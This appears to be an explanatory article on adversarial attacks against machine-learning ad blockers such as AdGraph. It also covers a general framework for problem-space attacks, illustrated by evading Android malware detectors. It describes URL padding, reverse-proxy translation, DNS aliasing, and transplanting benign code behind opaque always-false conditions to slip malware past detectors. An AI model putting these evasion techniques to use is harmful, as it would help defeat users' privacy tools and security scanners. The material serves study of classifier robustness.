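# Evading machine-learning ad blockers with changes a real web page can carry

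## How learned ad blockers decide, and what it takes to fool one

An ad blocker is software that stops a browser from loading or showing ads and tracking content. Most ad blockers use filter lists, which are long files of rules that volunteers write by hand to describe known ads and trackers. Researchers have also built learned ad blockers, which use a trained classifier to decide what to block. Both kinds reduce the income of publishers (the owners of the sites people visit) and ad networks (the outside companies whose servers deliver the ads). *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) quotes a projection that ad blocking would cost publishers between $16 billion and $78 billion in 2020. Even the lower figure would give publishers a strong motive to evade ad blockers.

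A publisher can often get an ad past a filter list by changing the ad's address. A classifier is harder to evade because it uses numbers that the blocker computes from the page, which the publisher can't set directly. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong, offers ways to calculate which numbers to change and by how much. Most of that research has focused on images, where an attacker can set any pixel to any value. A publisher has far less freedom, because the altered page must still load the ad and look right to the visitor.

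### One ad on one page

Take a news site whose front page carries a single banner. Somewhere in the page's HTML the publisher has placed a tag like this:

`<script async src="//AD-NETWORK/banner/show.js?size=300x250"></script>`

As the browser reads the HTML, it builds the DOM, the tree of elements that make up the page. When it reaches the script tag, it sends a request (a fetch of one resource) to the ad network's server. The script arrives, runs, and inserts an image element into the page. That element triggers a second request, this time for the picture, and the banner appears.

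A filter list can stop this at two points. A network rule matches the address of a request, so the rule `/banner/show.js` would cancel the first fetch and nothing further would happen. Real network rules look much like this invented one. *SST-Guard* (Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2026) cites edits to EasyPrivacy, a widely used list of trackers, including one that adds `/ccm/collect?` and another that adds `?id=GTM-*&l=gtmDataLayer`, where the asterisk stands for any text. A cosmetic rule matches an element in the DOM and hides it. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertorials in news outlets, applied both kinds of rule, testing every element of each rendered page against the cosmetic rules and following the lists' exceptions for particular domains.

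Somebody has to notice each new address and write a rule for it. Small groups of volunteers still maintain such lists, including EasyList, which has existed since 2005 and which *RegTrack* (2026) describes as the primary list for AdBlock, AdGuard and uBlock Origin. *ADGRAPH* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) reports that EasyList held 72,660 rules in November 2018. Maintainers tend to add rules and seldom revise old ones, so unused rules accumulate. *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises research which found that roughly 90% of EasyList's blocking rules go unused in typical browsing. Rules that wrongly block harmless content can survive for weeks or months.

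Evading a rule takes much less work than writing one. The ad network can rename the file or move it to a new domain that an algorithm generates every few days. The publisher can relay the script through its own server, or set up a DNS alias (a CNAME record) that makes the ad network's machine look like a subdomain of the news site. *SoK*, a review of web tracking (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), reports that about one in ten of the 10,000 most popular sites used such aliases for tracking.

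In *SoK*, a systematic review of tracker detectors, Rieder, Raschke and colleagues (2026) distinguish evasion from circumvention, which people often confuse. Adversarial examples are a means of evasion, in which the detector examines the content and wrongly classifies it as harmless. In circumvention, the content never reaches the detector.

### AdGraph: from a page load to a label

AdGraph is the best-studied target among learned ad blockers. Iqbal and colleagues built it because each earlier method relied on one kind of evidence, such as the address or the code of a single script, and an opponent could usually change that evidence. AdGraph's classifier uses both the request itself and the circumstances that led to it.

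Iqbal and colleagues modified Chromium, the open-source browser that underlies Chrome, to record every new or altered page element and every outgoing request, along with the script that caused it. They changed Blink, which fetches resources and parses and renders pages, and V8, which runs JavaScript. A browser extension can only infer which script was responsible by inspecting the chain of function calls, and code can evade that inspection. When they used an extension instead, recall (the share of ad and tracker requests that the classifier catches) fell by 16%.

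The browser builds a graph from these records, with four types of node: HTML elements, scripts, network resources, and a single node for the parser, which accounts for whatever was in the original HTML. Structural edges join parents to children and siblings to each other. Modification edges run from a script, or from the parser, to an element that it created or changed. Network edges run from the element or script that triggered a request to the requested resource. For the banner, a modification edge runs from the parser to the script tag, and a network edge runs from the tag to `show.js`. A modification edge also runs from the running script to the new image element, and a network edge runs from that element to the picture.

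Before the browser sends a request, AdGraph turns the relevant part of the graph into a fixed list of numbers, the features. Zhu and colleagues count 65 of them (the 2018 text has 64), in two groups:

- Content features describe the request taken alone. They include the length of its URL, whether the URL contains advertising keywords such as "banner" or dimensions typical of ads, whether it contains a semicolon, and whether the resource comes from the publisher's own domain.
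- Structural features describe the surroundings: how many nodes and edges the graph has so far, how many siblings the element has, what attributes its parent carries, whether a script inserted it, and how densely its neighbourhood is connected.

Some of these features separate ads from other content fairly well. More than 90% of the ads in the AdGraph data came from third-party domains, and their URLs were longer on average. Among requests whose parent was a script tag, the parents of ads were three times as likely to have the `async` attribute, which industry guidelines require of ad scripts. Leaving out the structural features lowered the classifier's recall by 8.7% and its precision (the share of blocked requests that really are ads or trackers) by 6.6%. Iqbal and colleagues also expected the structural features to resist tampering, because changing them would require an attacker to alter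 the element's neighbours, and then their neighbours. They based this on the design of the features and did not test it against an attacker.

The classifier is a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the URL exceeds a certain length or whether a script inserted the element, and then votes "ad" or "non-ad". The trees differ because each one trains on a different random sample of the data and selects the feature for each test from a small random subset. The majority vote determines the label, and the blocker stops any request labeled "ad" before it leaves the browser.

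To test this, Iqbal and colleagues loaded the home pages of the 10,000 most popular sites on the Alexa ranking. They got usable data from 8,998 and used eight filter lists to label 540,341 requested URLs. AdGraph agreed with the lists 95.33% of the time, with 89.1% precision and 86.6% recall. Only about 19% of the URLs were ads or trackers, so a classifier that labeled every URL "non-ad" would have been 81% accurate. Recall is more informative. At 86.6%, AdGraph missed roughly one in seven listed ads and trackers even without an attack.

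The lists used to measure AdGraph's accuracy also contain mistakes. Iqbal and colleagues inspected 282 images that AdGraph had flagged and the lists had not, and judged 132 of them to be real ads or trackers, so AdGraph's true accuracy may be somewhat higher than the reported figure. That figure is also old, since the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020 and used a crawl from 2018.

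Perceptual ad blockers, another family of learned blockers, search images of ads or of the rendered page for visual signs such as the word "sponsored". AdGraph does not analyze the image in a banner, so attacks on perceptual blockers can use far more of the existing image research than attacks on AdGraph can.

### Who runs a learned blocker in 2026

Very few people use machine-learning detectors to block ads. Rieder and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of tracker detectors, plus 16 supplementary studies that include ad detectors, and found that detectors "are not widely deployed". They think this is because researchers optimised for test scores, while browsers needed something that uses little computing power, is easy to interpret and can be repaired one rule at a time. Filter lists already meet those needs. Accuracy does not seem to be the obstacle, since detectors have scored in the eighties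 and nineties for years. The review grades detectors on three levels of readiness. At the lowest, researchers only discuss deployment; at the middle, a prototype runs in a laboratory; and at the highest, somebody has adapted the detector for use and tested it under realistic conditions. Few detectors reach the highest level. One that does is AdFlush, a recent detector light enough to run in the browser as pages load.

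Browsers mostly fit this pattern. According to Vekaria and colleagues, Firefox and Edge block trackers using a list maintained by the company Disconnect, and Chrome ships with no filter list of its own. Brave uses its own curated list together with PageGraph, a recorder of page execution inspired by AdGraph. Safari is the main exception. Since 2017 it has, in some form, combined a blocklist with a machine-learning classifier that runs on the user's device, though the classifier identifies trackers rather than removing banners.

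Other browsers rely on extensions to block ads, but Chrome has restricted what extensions can do. Its older extension interface let a blocker inspect each request and cancel it immediately. The replacement, Manifest V3, does not, and uBlock Origin left the Chrome Web Store in 2025 as a result. The same restriction would apply to any extension that tried to run a classifier on every request.

The attacks on AdGraph target a research system, and nobody has good data on what publishers would do if millions of people used such a system. Rieder and colleagues also say the extent of real-world evasion is unknown because so few detectors are in use.

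### How an attacker searches for an adversarial example

Write the features of an ad request as a list of numbers $x$. The attacker wants a perturbation $\eta$, a second list of the same length, such that the classifier labels $x$ an ad and $x + \eta$ a non-ad. Usually the attacker also accepts a limit on the size of $\eta$. The most common measure is the L-infinity norm, which is simply the largest change made to any one feature:

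$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon$$

For images this makes good sense. If no pixel moves by more than a small $\epsilon$, a person will probably not notice.

To find $\eta$, the attacker uses the classifier's loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the true label, here "ad". The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each feature, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that feature goes up slightly. The fast gradient sign method takes one jump in the direction that raises the loss, $\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, keeping only the plus or minus sign for each feature. A single jump often misses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

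$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big(x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step. The clipping function pulls any feature that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value back to the edge of the permitted range. (Despite the name, the procedure climbs: it makes the loss larger.)

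A random forest has no useful gradient because adding one character to a URL normally changes none of the hundred trees' votes, until the length crosses a tree's threshold and that tree's vote flips at once. The attacker therefore trains a neural network, called a surrogate model, to reproduce the forest's labels, runs PGD on the network, and tries the result on the forest. This can work because examples that fool one model frequently fool another that does the same task.

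An attacker who knows more about the classifier can build a better surrogate. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters, and needs no surrogate when the model has gradients. Zhu and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who does not know the model's internals but knows the training data and the feature definitions, and can query the classifier for its label on any input. Researchers commonly use "black-box" for an attacker who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

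Zhu and colleagues assume grey-box access for A4, their attack on AdGraph. The assumption seems fair because the training data came from a crawl of public home pages, which anyone can repeat, and a publisher can install the blocker and test pages against it repeatedly.

### Four features and an impossible page

We can now run plain PGD on the banner's script request, using four features from AdGraph's set with invented values. The script tag has 5 sibling elements, and its URL is 200 characters long, contains an ad keyword, and has no semicolon. Classifiers of this kind usually work with scaled numbers, so we divide the sibling count by a maximum of 20 and the URL length by a maximum of 400. We encode yes as 1 and no as 0, which gives $x = (0.25,\ 0.50,\ 1,\ 0)$.

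Let $\epsilon$ be 0.4 and $\alpha$ be 0.1. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has the signs minus, minus, minus, plus at every step, so that fewer siblings, a shorter URL, no keyword and a semicolon would all make the request look less like an ad. Because the signs stay the same, four steps use up the allowance.

| Feature | On the page | Scaled | After PGD | What the page would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
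| Sibling elements | 5 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −3 elements |
| URL length | 200 characters | 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 characters |
| Ad keyword in URL | yes | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 of a keyword |
| Semicolon in URL | no | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 of a semicolon |

No real page could produce this example, even though no feature has moved by more than 0.4 and the surrogate may well label it a non-ad. A page cannot have minus three elements, and a URL either contains a semicolon or does not. Only the URL length is possible in a real request, and even then the 40 characters must hold the server's name and whatever the ad network needs to choose an ad.

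Moving each number to the nearest legal value, the obvious repair, does not reliably preserve the attack. The sibling count becomes 0, which is legal but would require the publisher to delete five elements that might include the site's menu. The keyword returns to 1 and the semicolon to 0, their original values, so half of the perturbation is lost and the request may well look like an ad again. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a limit of 0.3. A yes/no feature must change by more than 0.5 to flip, so it can never flip under that limit, while a count can still change considerably. Using one $\epsilon$ for all features does not account for this difference between flipping a yes/no feature and lengthening an address.

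PGD also mishandles AdGraph's categorical features, such as request type (image, script, frame and so on). Each feature is encoded as a set of columns, with a 1 in exactly one column and 0 in the rest, and AdGraph's five categorical features take up more than 250 columns. PGD does not enforce this rule, so it can produce a request that is both an image and a script. Zhu and colleagues ran plain PGD on 2,000 ad requests, keeping every value between 0 and 1 to rule out negative counts, and none of the results corresponded to a page that a browser could render.

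A feature vector can contain only legal values and still not describe any possible page, because changing one feature can change others. If the publisher adds one sibling next to the script tag, the total numbers of nodes and edges in the graph also rise, and the page's average connectivity may shift. An attacker cannot avoid these side effects, even when they don't help.

The difficulty is that the feature mapping, which turns a page into numbers, is easy to run forwards, but nobody can run it backwards to turn 65 chosen numbers into a web page. The attacker calculates with lists of numbers, in feature space, but can only change real pages, in problem space (which Zhu and colleagues call application space). The size of a perturbation in feature space is also a poor guide to its effect in problem space. For example, a visitor may not see any change when a thousand hidden paragraphs are added,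 but removing one element can ruin the page.

Zhu and colleagues call a perturbation actionable if some valid page produces the altered numbers, the request on that page still fetches the ad, and the page still looks and works as it did before. These conditions apply to the page and set no limit on $\epsilon$. In the banner example, adding a few unused characters to the end of the URL lengthens it without breaking anything, provided the ad network's server ignores them. Renaming the `banner` directory removes the keyword, but only the ad network can make its server respond to the new name.

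## A general account of feasible attacks

Other kinds of attack also have to alter an object without breaking it. Disguised malware must still run, and a phishing page must still imitate its target. *CaFA* (2025) uses phishing to show that changing only the numbers that describe a page can produce a description of a page nobody could build. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out to describe all such attacks with one set of definitions, which they tested on Android malware. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version under the same title. Most of the original examples come from software, but the definitions fit the banner page just as well.

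### From pages to numbers, and the missing way back

Let $z$ be an object in problem space. For AdGraph that means a page together with one ad request on it. The feature mapping $\varphi$ turns the object into a list of numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$, and the classifier computes a score $h_i(x)$ for each possible label $i$. An attacker who wants the label $t$ tries to make this quantity negative:

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

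The function $f_t$ is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the label the attacker wants. An ad blocker has only two labels, so $f_t$ is the score for "ad" minus the score for "non-ad". If the score is the share of votes and 60 of AdGraph's 100 trees vote "ad", then $f_t$ is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the attacker has to change the votes of at least eleven trees to bring it below zero. An attacker who wants a safety margin can aim for a value below some $-\kappa$.

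In feature space, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ with $f_t(x + \delta) < 0$. (The PGD formulas used $\eta$ for the perturbation, but Pierazzi and colleagues use $\eta$ for something else.) A set of limits $\Omega$ restricts the search, for instance to perturbations that do not reduce the node count.

In problem space, the attacker changes a page by applying transformations, because a page is not a vector to which $\delta$ can be added. Each transformation takes a page and returns another page, for example by inserting a hidden paragraph, renaming a file, or wrapping the script tag in an extra container. A chain of transformations, $\mathbf{T} = T_n \circ \dots \circ T_1$, applies $T_1$ first and $T_n$ last. The attacker needs a chain for which $f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) < 0$.

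The difficulty of getting from $x + \delta$ back to a page is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. Some lists of numbers correspond to no page, while many pages can share the same list. For example, AdGraph may compute the same list for two front pages that differ only in the wording of their headlines.

Attacks on image classifiers mostly avoid this problem. Nobody can invert the mapping from pixels to a neural network's internal features either, but it is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels to find which ones to change. AdGraph's mapping counts elements and checks addresses for keywords, operations that have no useful derivative. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) also notes that running a feature vector is not feasible, so an attack that stays in feature space has to assume that the object still works.

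### What the altered page has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues name four kinds of constraint that anyone designing a problem-space attack should state in advance. A chain of transformations is valid only if the resulting object satisfies the full set of constraints, called $\Gamma$.

The available transformations are the edits the attacker can make automatically. A publisher can insert elements anywhere in its own page but can't change how the ad network's server reads a URL, while the ad network controls its server but can't insert elements anywhere it likes in the publisher's page. Two attackers with the same goal and the same page can therefore have quite different search spaces.

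Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. Pierazzi and colleagues count the two as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a suite. For the news site, the tests might check that the banner loads, the menu opens and the search box returns articles. The definition relies on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) divides the requirement into three parts for Windows malware. The altered file must keep its format, remain executable and remain malicious. For a web page, the equivalents would be that the browser can parse it, that it runs and that it still fetches the ad.

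Plausibility requires that a person who inspects the object take it for an ordinary one of its kind. A page with ten thousand empty elements in its footer might pass every functional test and look normal to a visitor, but someone reading its source would notice them at once. How strict this constraint should be depends on who is likely to inspect the page. For a publisher, that could be only visitors or also the volunteers who maintain filter lists.

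An attack is robust to preprocessing if it still works after the defender cleans or simplifies the object before classifying it. If a publisher lengthens an ad's URL with unused parameters, a blocker can cancel the attack by stripping them before it measures the URL. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack which revealed that a PDF malware detector relied on whether a file contained font objects. Such an accidental dependence is easy for an attacker to exploit and equally easy for a defender to remove.

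Their formal version of this last constraint looks too strict, because it requires each preprocessing step $\mathbf{A}$ to leave the altered object unchanged, $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$. A blocker that deletes HTML comments would change almost any page and violate the equation, even if the attack never touched a comment. The attacker only needs the page to still be labeled "non-ad" after preprocessing. Cortellazzi and colleagues list "absent artifacts" instead of robustness to preprocessing, which emphasizes the telltale traces an attack leaves behind.

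The constraints on pages, $\Gamma$, determine the limits on feature values, $\Omega$. For example, if the publisher can add elements but not delete them, the node count can only rise. But $\Gamma$ also contains requirements that AdGraph's features don't measure, such as whether the menu opens.

### Side effects and the step from δ to δ + η

Suppose the attacker has found a promising $\delta$ and edits the page to produce it. Side effects, such as the edge that comes with each new node, will usually carry the page's features away from $x + \delta$. In an Android app, a new call to a system function needs valid parameters and may need imported code, each of which can switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues collect these extra changes in a vector $\eta$ of side-effect features:

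$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

They compare the side effects $\eta$ to projection in numerical optimisation. The perturbation $\delta$ lands at a point that corresponds to no valid object, and $\eta$ is the step from there to one that does. The attacker did not choose that step to fool the classifier, so it may help or hurt the attack. The step also depends on the object. The same insertion can have different side effects in two pages, so an attacker can't work out a complete table of side effects once and reuse it.

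A small example shows how much depends on the edit. The banner's script tag has five siblings, so its container has seven connections, six to its children and one to its own parent. The whole page has 200 nodes and 199 edges, counting only those between parents and children. (AdGraph also draws edges between siblings and others for scripts, which are left out here to keep the arithmetic simple.) An invented linear classifier gives the request a score of +0.6, and any score above zero means "ad". Each added node lowers the score by 0.12, each added edge raises it by 0.02, and each added connection on the ad's container raises it by 0.2.

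The attacker wants ten more nodes and nothing else, so $\delta = (+10, 0, 0)$. This would lower the score by 1.2, to −0.6.

| Version | Nodes | Edges | Connections of the ad's container | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 200 | 199 | 7 | +0.6 | ad |
| What the attacker wants, $x + \delta$ | 210 | 199 | 7 | −0.6 | non-ad |
| One new element in each of ten containers, including the ad's | 210 | 209 | 8 | −0.2 | non-ad |
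| All ten in the ad's container | 210 | 209 | 17 | +1.6 | ad |

No page can have the features in the second row, because a tree with 210 nodes has 209 edges. Spreading the ten elements over ten parents gives $\eta = (0, +10, +1)$, which cuts the planned margin below zero by two thirds but still evades the blocker. Putting all ten beside the ad gives $\eta = (0, +10, +10)$. The node count matches the attacker's target, but the request now looks more like an ad than it did at the start. Putting all ten in the footer, away from the ad, would have given −0.4, the best result of the three.

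The safety margin matters too. With six new nodes, the planned score would have been −0.12, a "non-ad". But spreading those nodes over six containers, including the ad's, adds six edges and one extra connection, which raises the score to +0.2, an "ad". Pierazzi and colleagues point out that when an attack barely crosses the boundary in feature space, its side effects can push it either way. If the attacker has already found the lowest score that $\Omega$ allows, side effects can only leave the score unchanged or raise it.

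Side effects are a problem only in some domains. Pierazzi and colleagues describe ten earlier attacks using their own framework and put the side effects at zero for those on images, audio and text. They are near zero for attacks on PDF files, where an attacker can add or remove parts of the file's tree. They are non-zero for an attack that hides malicious JavaScript inside harmless code and for one that transplants code between Android apps.

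### When a feasible attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can succeed only if some perturbation within $\Omega$ succeeds in feature space. Suppose a publisher has found edits that work. The difference between the new page's features and the old page's is then a perturbation that fools the classifier, because the classifier uses only the features. It also satisfies $\Omega$, because $\Omega$ contains only limits that every valid page obeys. So if no such perturbation exists, no edits to the page will work.

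Calculating with numbers takes much less work than building pages, so it is a useful first check. But it works only if the limits in $\Omega$ follow from the constraints on pages. The L-infinity limit does not, so a classifier that withstands every perturbation within $\epsilon$ may still be evaded by a trivial edit that flips a yes/no feature. A failed run of PGD is also weak evidence because the method can miss perturbations that would evade the classifier.

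The sufficient condition also requires the attacker to know, for every perturbation that $\Omega$ allows, a valid chain of transformations that produces exactly that perturbation, with no side effects. The attacker can then carry out any $\delta$ that works. The proof builds the chain one feature at a time, with each step changing a single number by the required amount and leaving the others unchanged. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image independently meets this requirement, but a publisher attacking AdGraph does not, since adding a node also adds an edge.

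This second requirement is much stronger than an attack needs. A publisher succeeds with one chain of edits that gets one ad past the blocker, no matter how many side effects the edits have or whether any of the thousands of other perturbations would work. Most practical cases fall between the two conditions, where the theory doesn't settle whether an attack exists and someone has to search for one. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest simplifying the search by restricting it to features that can change independently of the rest. URL length may be such a feature if the URL is padded with text that the server ignores and that contains no advertising keywords.

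### Starting from the gradient or from the edits

In a gradient-driven search, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient to work out which features should change and in what direction, then looks for edits that roughly produce those changes. This requires an approximate inverse of the feature mapping, which can be as simple as a list of which edit changes which feature. In the ten-node example, following the gradient means adding nodes while avoiding connections on the ad's container, so the attacker will choose the footer. The gradient can also lead towards combinations of feature values that no page has.

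In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts with the edits, tries some at random, checks the classifier's response and builds on whatever helped. The attack on PDF detectors did this with genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates a population of files and keeps the best. An attack that disguises the authorship of source code used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. Every candidate is a real object, so its score already includes the side effects of the edits, and the attacker needs neither a gradient nor a surrogate model. However, the search has to test many candidates, and for a web page each test might mean building the page, loading it in a browser and querying the blocker.

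The two approaches combine easily. A4, for example, feeds the features of the page it has actually built back into a gradient search. Ling and colleagues object to another survey's sorting of all malware attacks into these two groups, and cite an attack based on reinforcement learning that they think belongs to neither. But Pierazzi and colleagues describe problem-driven search as learning from experience which mutations work, so reinforcement learning could reasonably count as problem-driven. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how broadly to read "problem-driven".

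How much side effects weaken a gradient-driven search has to be measured, and the loss may sometimes be small. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a refined version of one Android feature set. It also cites earlier work that mapped perturbations directly onto files. The resulting files did not have quite the intended features, but they still evaded anti-malware scanners.

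### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their scheme on DREBIN, a detector that represents an Android app as a long list of yes/no features, each recording whether the app contains a particular component, such as a permission or a web address. A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each feature a weight and labels the app as malware if the weights of the features present add up to more than zero. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and training data.

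The attack only adds code, and all of that code except the conditions that guard it comes from real, harmless apps:

1. For each of the 500 features that count most strongly towards "harmless", the attacker finds up to five donor apps that have the feature and cuts out the code responsible, along with whatever that code needs in order to work.
2. The attacker inserts each piece into a nearly empty app and records which features appear. This gives an estimate of the side effects, and the attacker discards any piece whose total effect points towards malware.
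3. For a given malicious app, the attacker ranks the pieces by how much they would lower its score and selects them in that order until the predicted total falls below zero. A piece may not add more than one new permission, and none that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.
4. The attacker inserts all the selected pieces at once and checks the real app against the classifier.

The attack is meant to preserve the malware's behaviour by placing each piece of new code behind a condition that is always false, which keeps it from running. Program analysis tools can recognise and delete code behind an ordinary "if false", so Pierazzi and colleagues built the conditions from random logical formulas that are very likely to be unsatisfiable but hard for an analyser to resolve. None of the formulas came out true in 100 million trials.

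They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious, and trained the classifiers on two thirds of the apps. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, they attacked only those that each classifier had caught, which were 5,330 for DREBIN's ordinary SVM and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. They ran two versions of the attack against each classifier, one that barely crosses the decision boundary and one that goes well past it.

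The reported success rate is 100% in all four settings, but it excludes every app on which the transplantation software crashed. The software finished without errors on 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting (the ordinary SVM with a narrow margin) and 73.3% in the hardest (Sec-SVM with a wide one). Pierazzi and colleagues exclude the crashes because they come from bugs in a research tool rather than the classifier. That is fair for testing whether the classifier offers any protection, but for an attacker using that tool, the success rates would have been 89.5% and 73.3%.

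Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, as its designers intended, but the finished apps were similar in size and other statistics to those made to evade the ordinary SVM, so counting changed features had overstated Sec-SVM's security.

### Who decides that the object still works

Pierazzi and colleagues argued that their altered apps kept working because the added code never runs, and they installed and started the apps on an emulator as a basic check. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 100 malicious apps using the released code. It produced only 4 altered apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, because the always-false conditions were incompatible with the tool that inserted them.

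With that fault repaired, the attack evaded both classifiers every time, but it changed far more features than estimated. Against DREBIN, the estimate was an average of 5.0 changed features per app, and the actual average was 20.7. The estimate included side effects from the transplanted pieces but not from the supporting code that the software pulled in during transplantation.

All 100 repaired apps could be built and installed. Scano and colleagues ran 50 of them on a phone, and every one failed at startup because Android rejected some of the added classes. After a second repair, all 50 ran. Scano and colleagues then compared the system functions each app called before and after the attack, during four minutes of automated use. In their results table, 32 of the 50 apps still made all their original calls, but their text gives the number as 38.

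These results don't refute the original experiment. Scano and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and their phone ran Android 11, which came out after the original work and may explain some of the failures. Their test can also fail apps that work. Four of the 50 apps altered by their own method failed it, and they blame two of those failures on the monitoring tool. But the re-test does show how much the result depends on the test. After the first repair, all of the apps installed but none ran, so whether they preserved their semantics depends on which of the two is required.

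The formal scheme takes the suite of tests as given, so it doesn't determine which tests are right. For malware the choice is fairly narrow, since the attacker cares mainly that the malicious part still works. A publisher cares about the whole page, and has to decide whether a banner that loads half a second later or a menu that shifts by a few pixels counts as damage. An automatic comparison of the page before and after the attack can't settle this, because two visits to the same unaltered news site can show different headlines and ads. Lax tests raise an attack's measured success rate, and a researcher who uses them doesn't lose visitors when the page breaks, as a publisher would.

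## What publishers and ad networks can change in a page

Breakage (damage to a page's appearance or function) drives away visitors, so a publisher has to know which edits are safe. A publisher also can't make many of the most useful edits itself, because they affect things that the ad network controls.

### Who controls what

The publisher writes the HTML of its pages, so it decides where the ad's script tag sits, which elements surround it and what those elements are called, and it can add elements anywhere. It also owns the site's domain name and the DNS records under it. The ad network runs the server that answers the ad's requests, so it decides which addresses work, what the script does and which picture the script loads. The publisher can put any address in the tag, but the ad network's server returns an error instead of an ad if it doesn't recognise the address.

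Neither publishers nor ad networks control the visitor's browser. Extensions insert and remove elements, and a slow connection changes the order in which scripts arrive. The page may also contain a comment widget, an analytics service and a cookie-consent notice from other companies, each adding its own elements. AdGraph counts the nodes and edges that exist at the time of each request. If the consent notice appears before the banner ad on one visit and after it on the next, the counts differ, and a perturbation that barely worked on the first visit may fail on the second.

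Attack papers differ in how much they assume the publisher and the ad network cooperate. Zhu and colleagues expect ad networks to resist large changes to their operations, so A4 makes its edits in the publisher's HTML. But some of those edits alter the ad's URL, which requires the ad network's help. *You Only Perturb Once* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the YOPO attack, assumes that the publisher and the ad network collude outright and can change the page, the URL and the ad's code. That seems plausible for an ad network that sells its own anti-blocking service, but a small news site that gets its ads from Google has little hope of persuading Google to install anything.

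### The parts of an ad's URL

Suppose the full URL of the banner's script is this:

`https://cdn.adnetwork.example/banner/show.js?size=300x250#top`

| Part | In the example | Who can change it | Does the change reach the server? | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Publisher, if the server supports the alternative | Yes, as a different kind of connection | Browsers refuse insecure scripts on secure pages |
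| Host | `cdn.adnetwork.example` | Ad network, or the publisher through its own DNS | It decides which server the browser contacts | The request goes to the wrong machine or to none |
| Path | `/banner/show.js` | Ad network | Yes | The server finds no such file |
| Query | `size=300x250` | Ad network; the publisher can add parts that the server ignores | Yes | The ad has the wrong size or doesn't load |
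| Fragment | `top` | Either | No, the browser keeps it | Usually nothing, unless the script reads its own URL |

The URL's path and query contain the word "banner" and the dimensions 300x250, both of which AdGraph checks for. AdGraph's keywords are a fixed list, so Zhu and colleagues replace them with strings that aren't on it. To make a URL longer, they append random characters as an unused query parameter. Most servers ignore unrecognized parameters, though some reject them, and a cache may treat every new query as a new file and fetch the script again.

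Shin and colleagues put the padding in the URL's fragment instead, the part that starts at the `#`. One of their examples adds nine characters, beginning with `#` and ending with a semicolon. The ad network's server receives the same request, so the publisher can make this change without anyone else's cooperation. A blocker can undo it just as easily by dropping the fragment before it computes the URL's features.

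The fragment can also hold far more text than a server would accept in the rest of the URL. When Shin and colleagues ran A4 on people.com, it added 128,849 `#` characters to a single URL. Everything after the first `#` stays in the browser, so the request could still succeed. That many characters in the path or query would probably have made it fail, since many servers refuse URLs longer than about 8,000 characters. Anyone reading the page's source would notice the padding.

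Shortening a URL is riskier. YOPO deletes parts of the URL but keeps the domain, and the server may need a deleted part to choose which ad to send.

### Translating altered URLs back

For changes that do reach the server, Zhu and colleagues propose a reverse proxy, a machine that stands in front of the ad network's servers and receives their requests. It would work like this for the banner:

1. The publisher and the ad network agree on a translation, for instance that `/k7/show.js?d=a3` stands for `/banner/show.js?size=300x250`.
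2. The publisher writes the altered URL into its page, keeping the scheme and host.
3. The browser sends the request to the ad network as usual, because the host is the same.
4. The proxy restores the original path and query and passes the request on, and the ad server answers without needing any modification.

Keeping the host guarantees that the request arrives. Zhu and colleagues point out that publishers and anti-blocking services already use similar arrangements against filter lists. However, the ad network has to run the proxy and keep its translations synchronized with every participating publisher. If it uses the same translation for all of them, a list maintainer can write a rule against `/k7/`. Using a separate translation for each publisher avoids this but adds work.

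### Changing the host

The host is the hardest part of a URL to change because it determines which machine the browser contacts. But changing it would help an attacker, since most ads come from third-party domains and AdGraph checks for this. Researchers usually separate first-party from third-party connections by the second-level domain, as Rieder and colleagues explain, so a subdomain of a news site counts as part of that site. An ad network that could serve its script from such a subdomain would therefore look like part of the site too.

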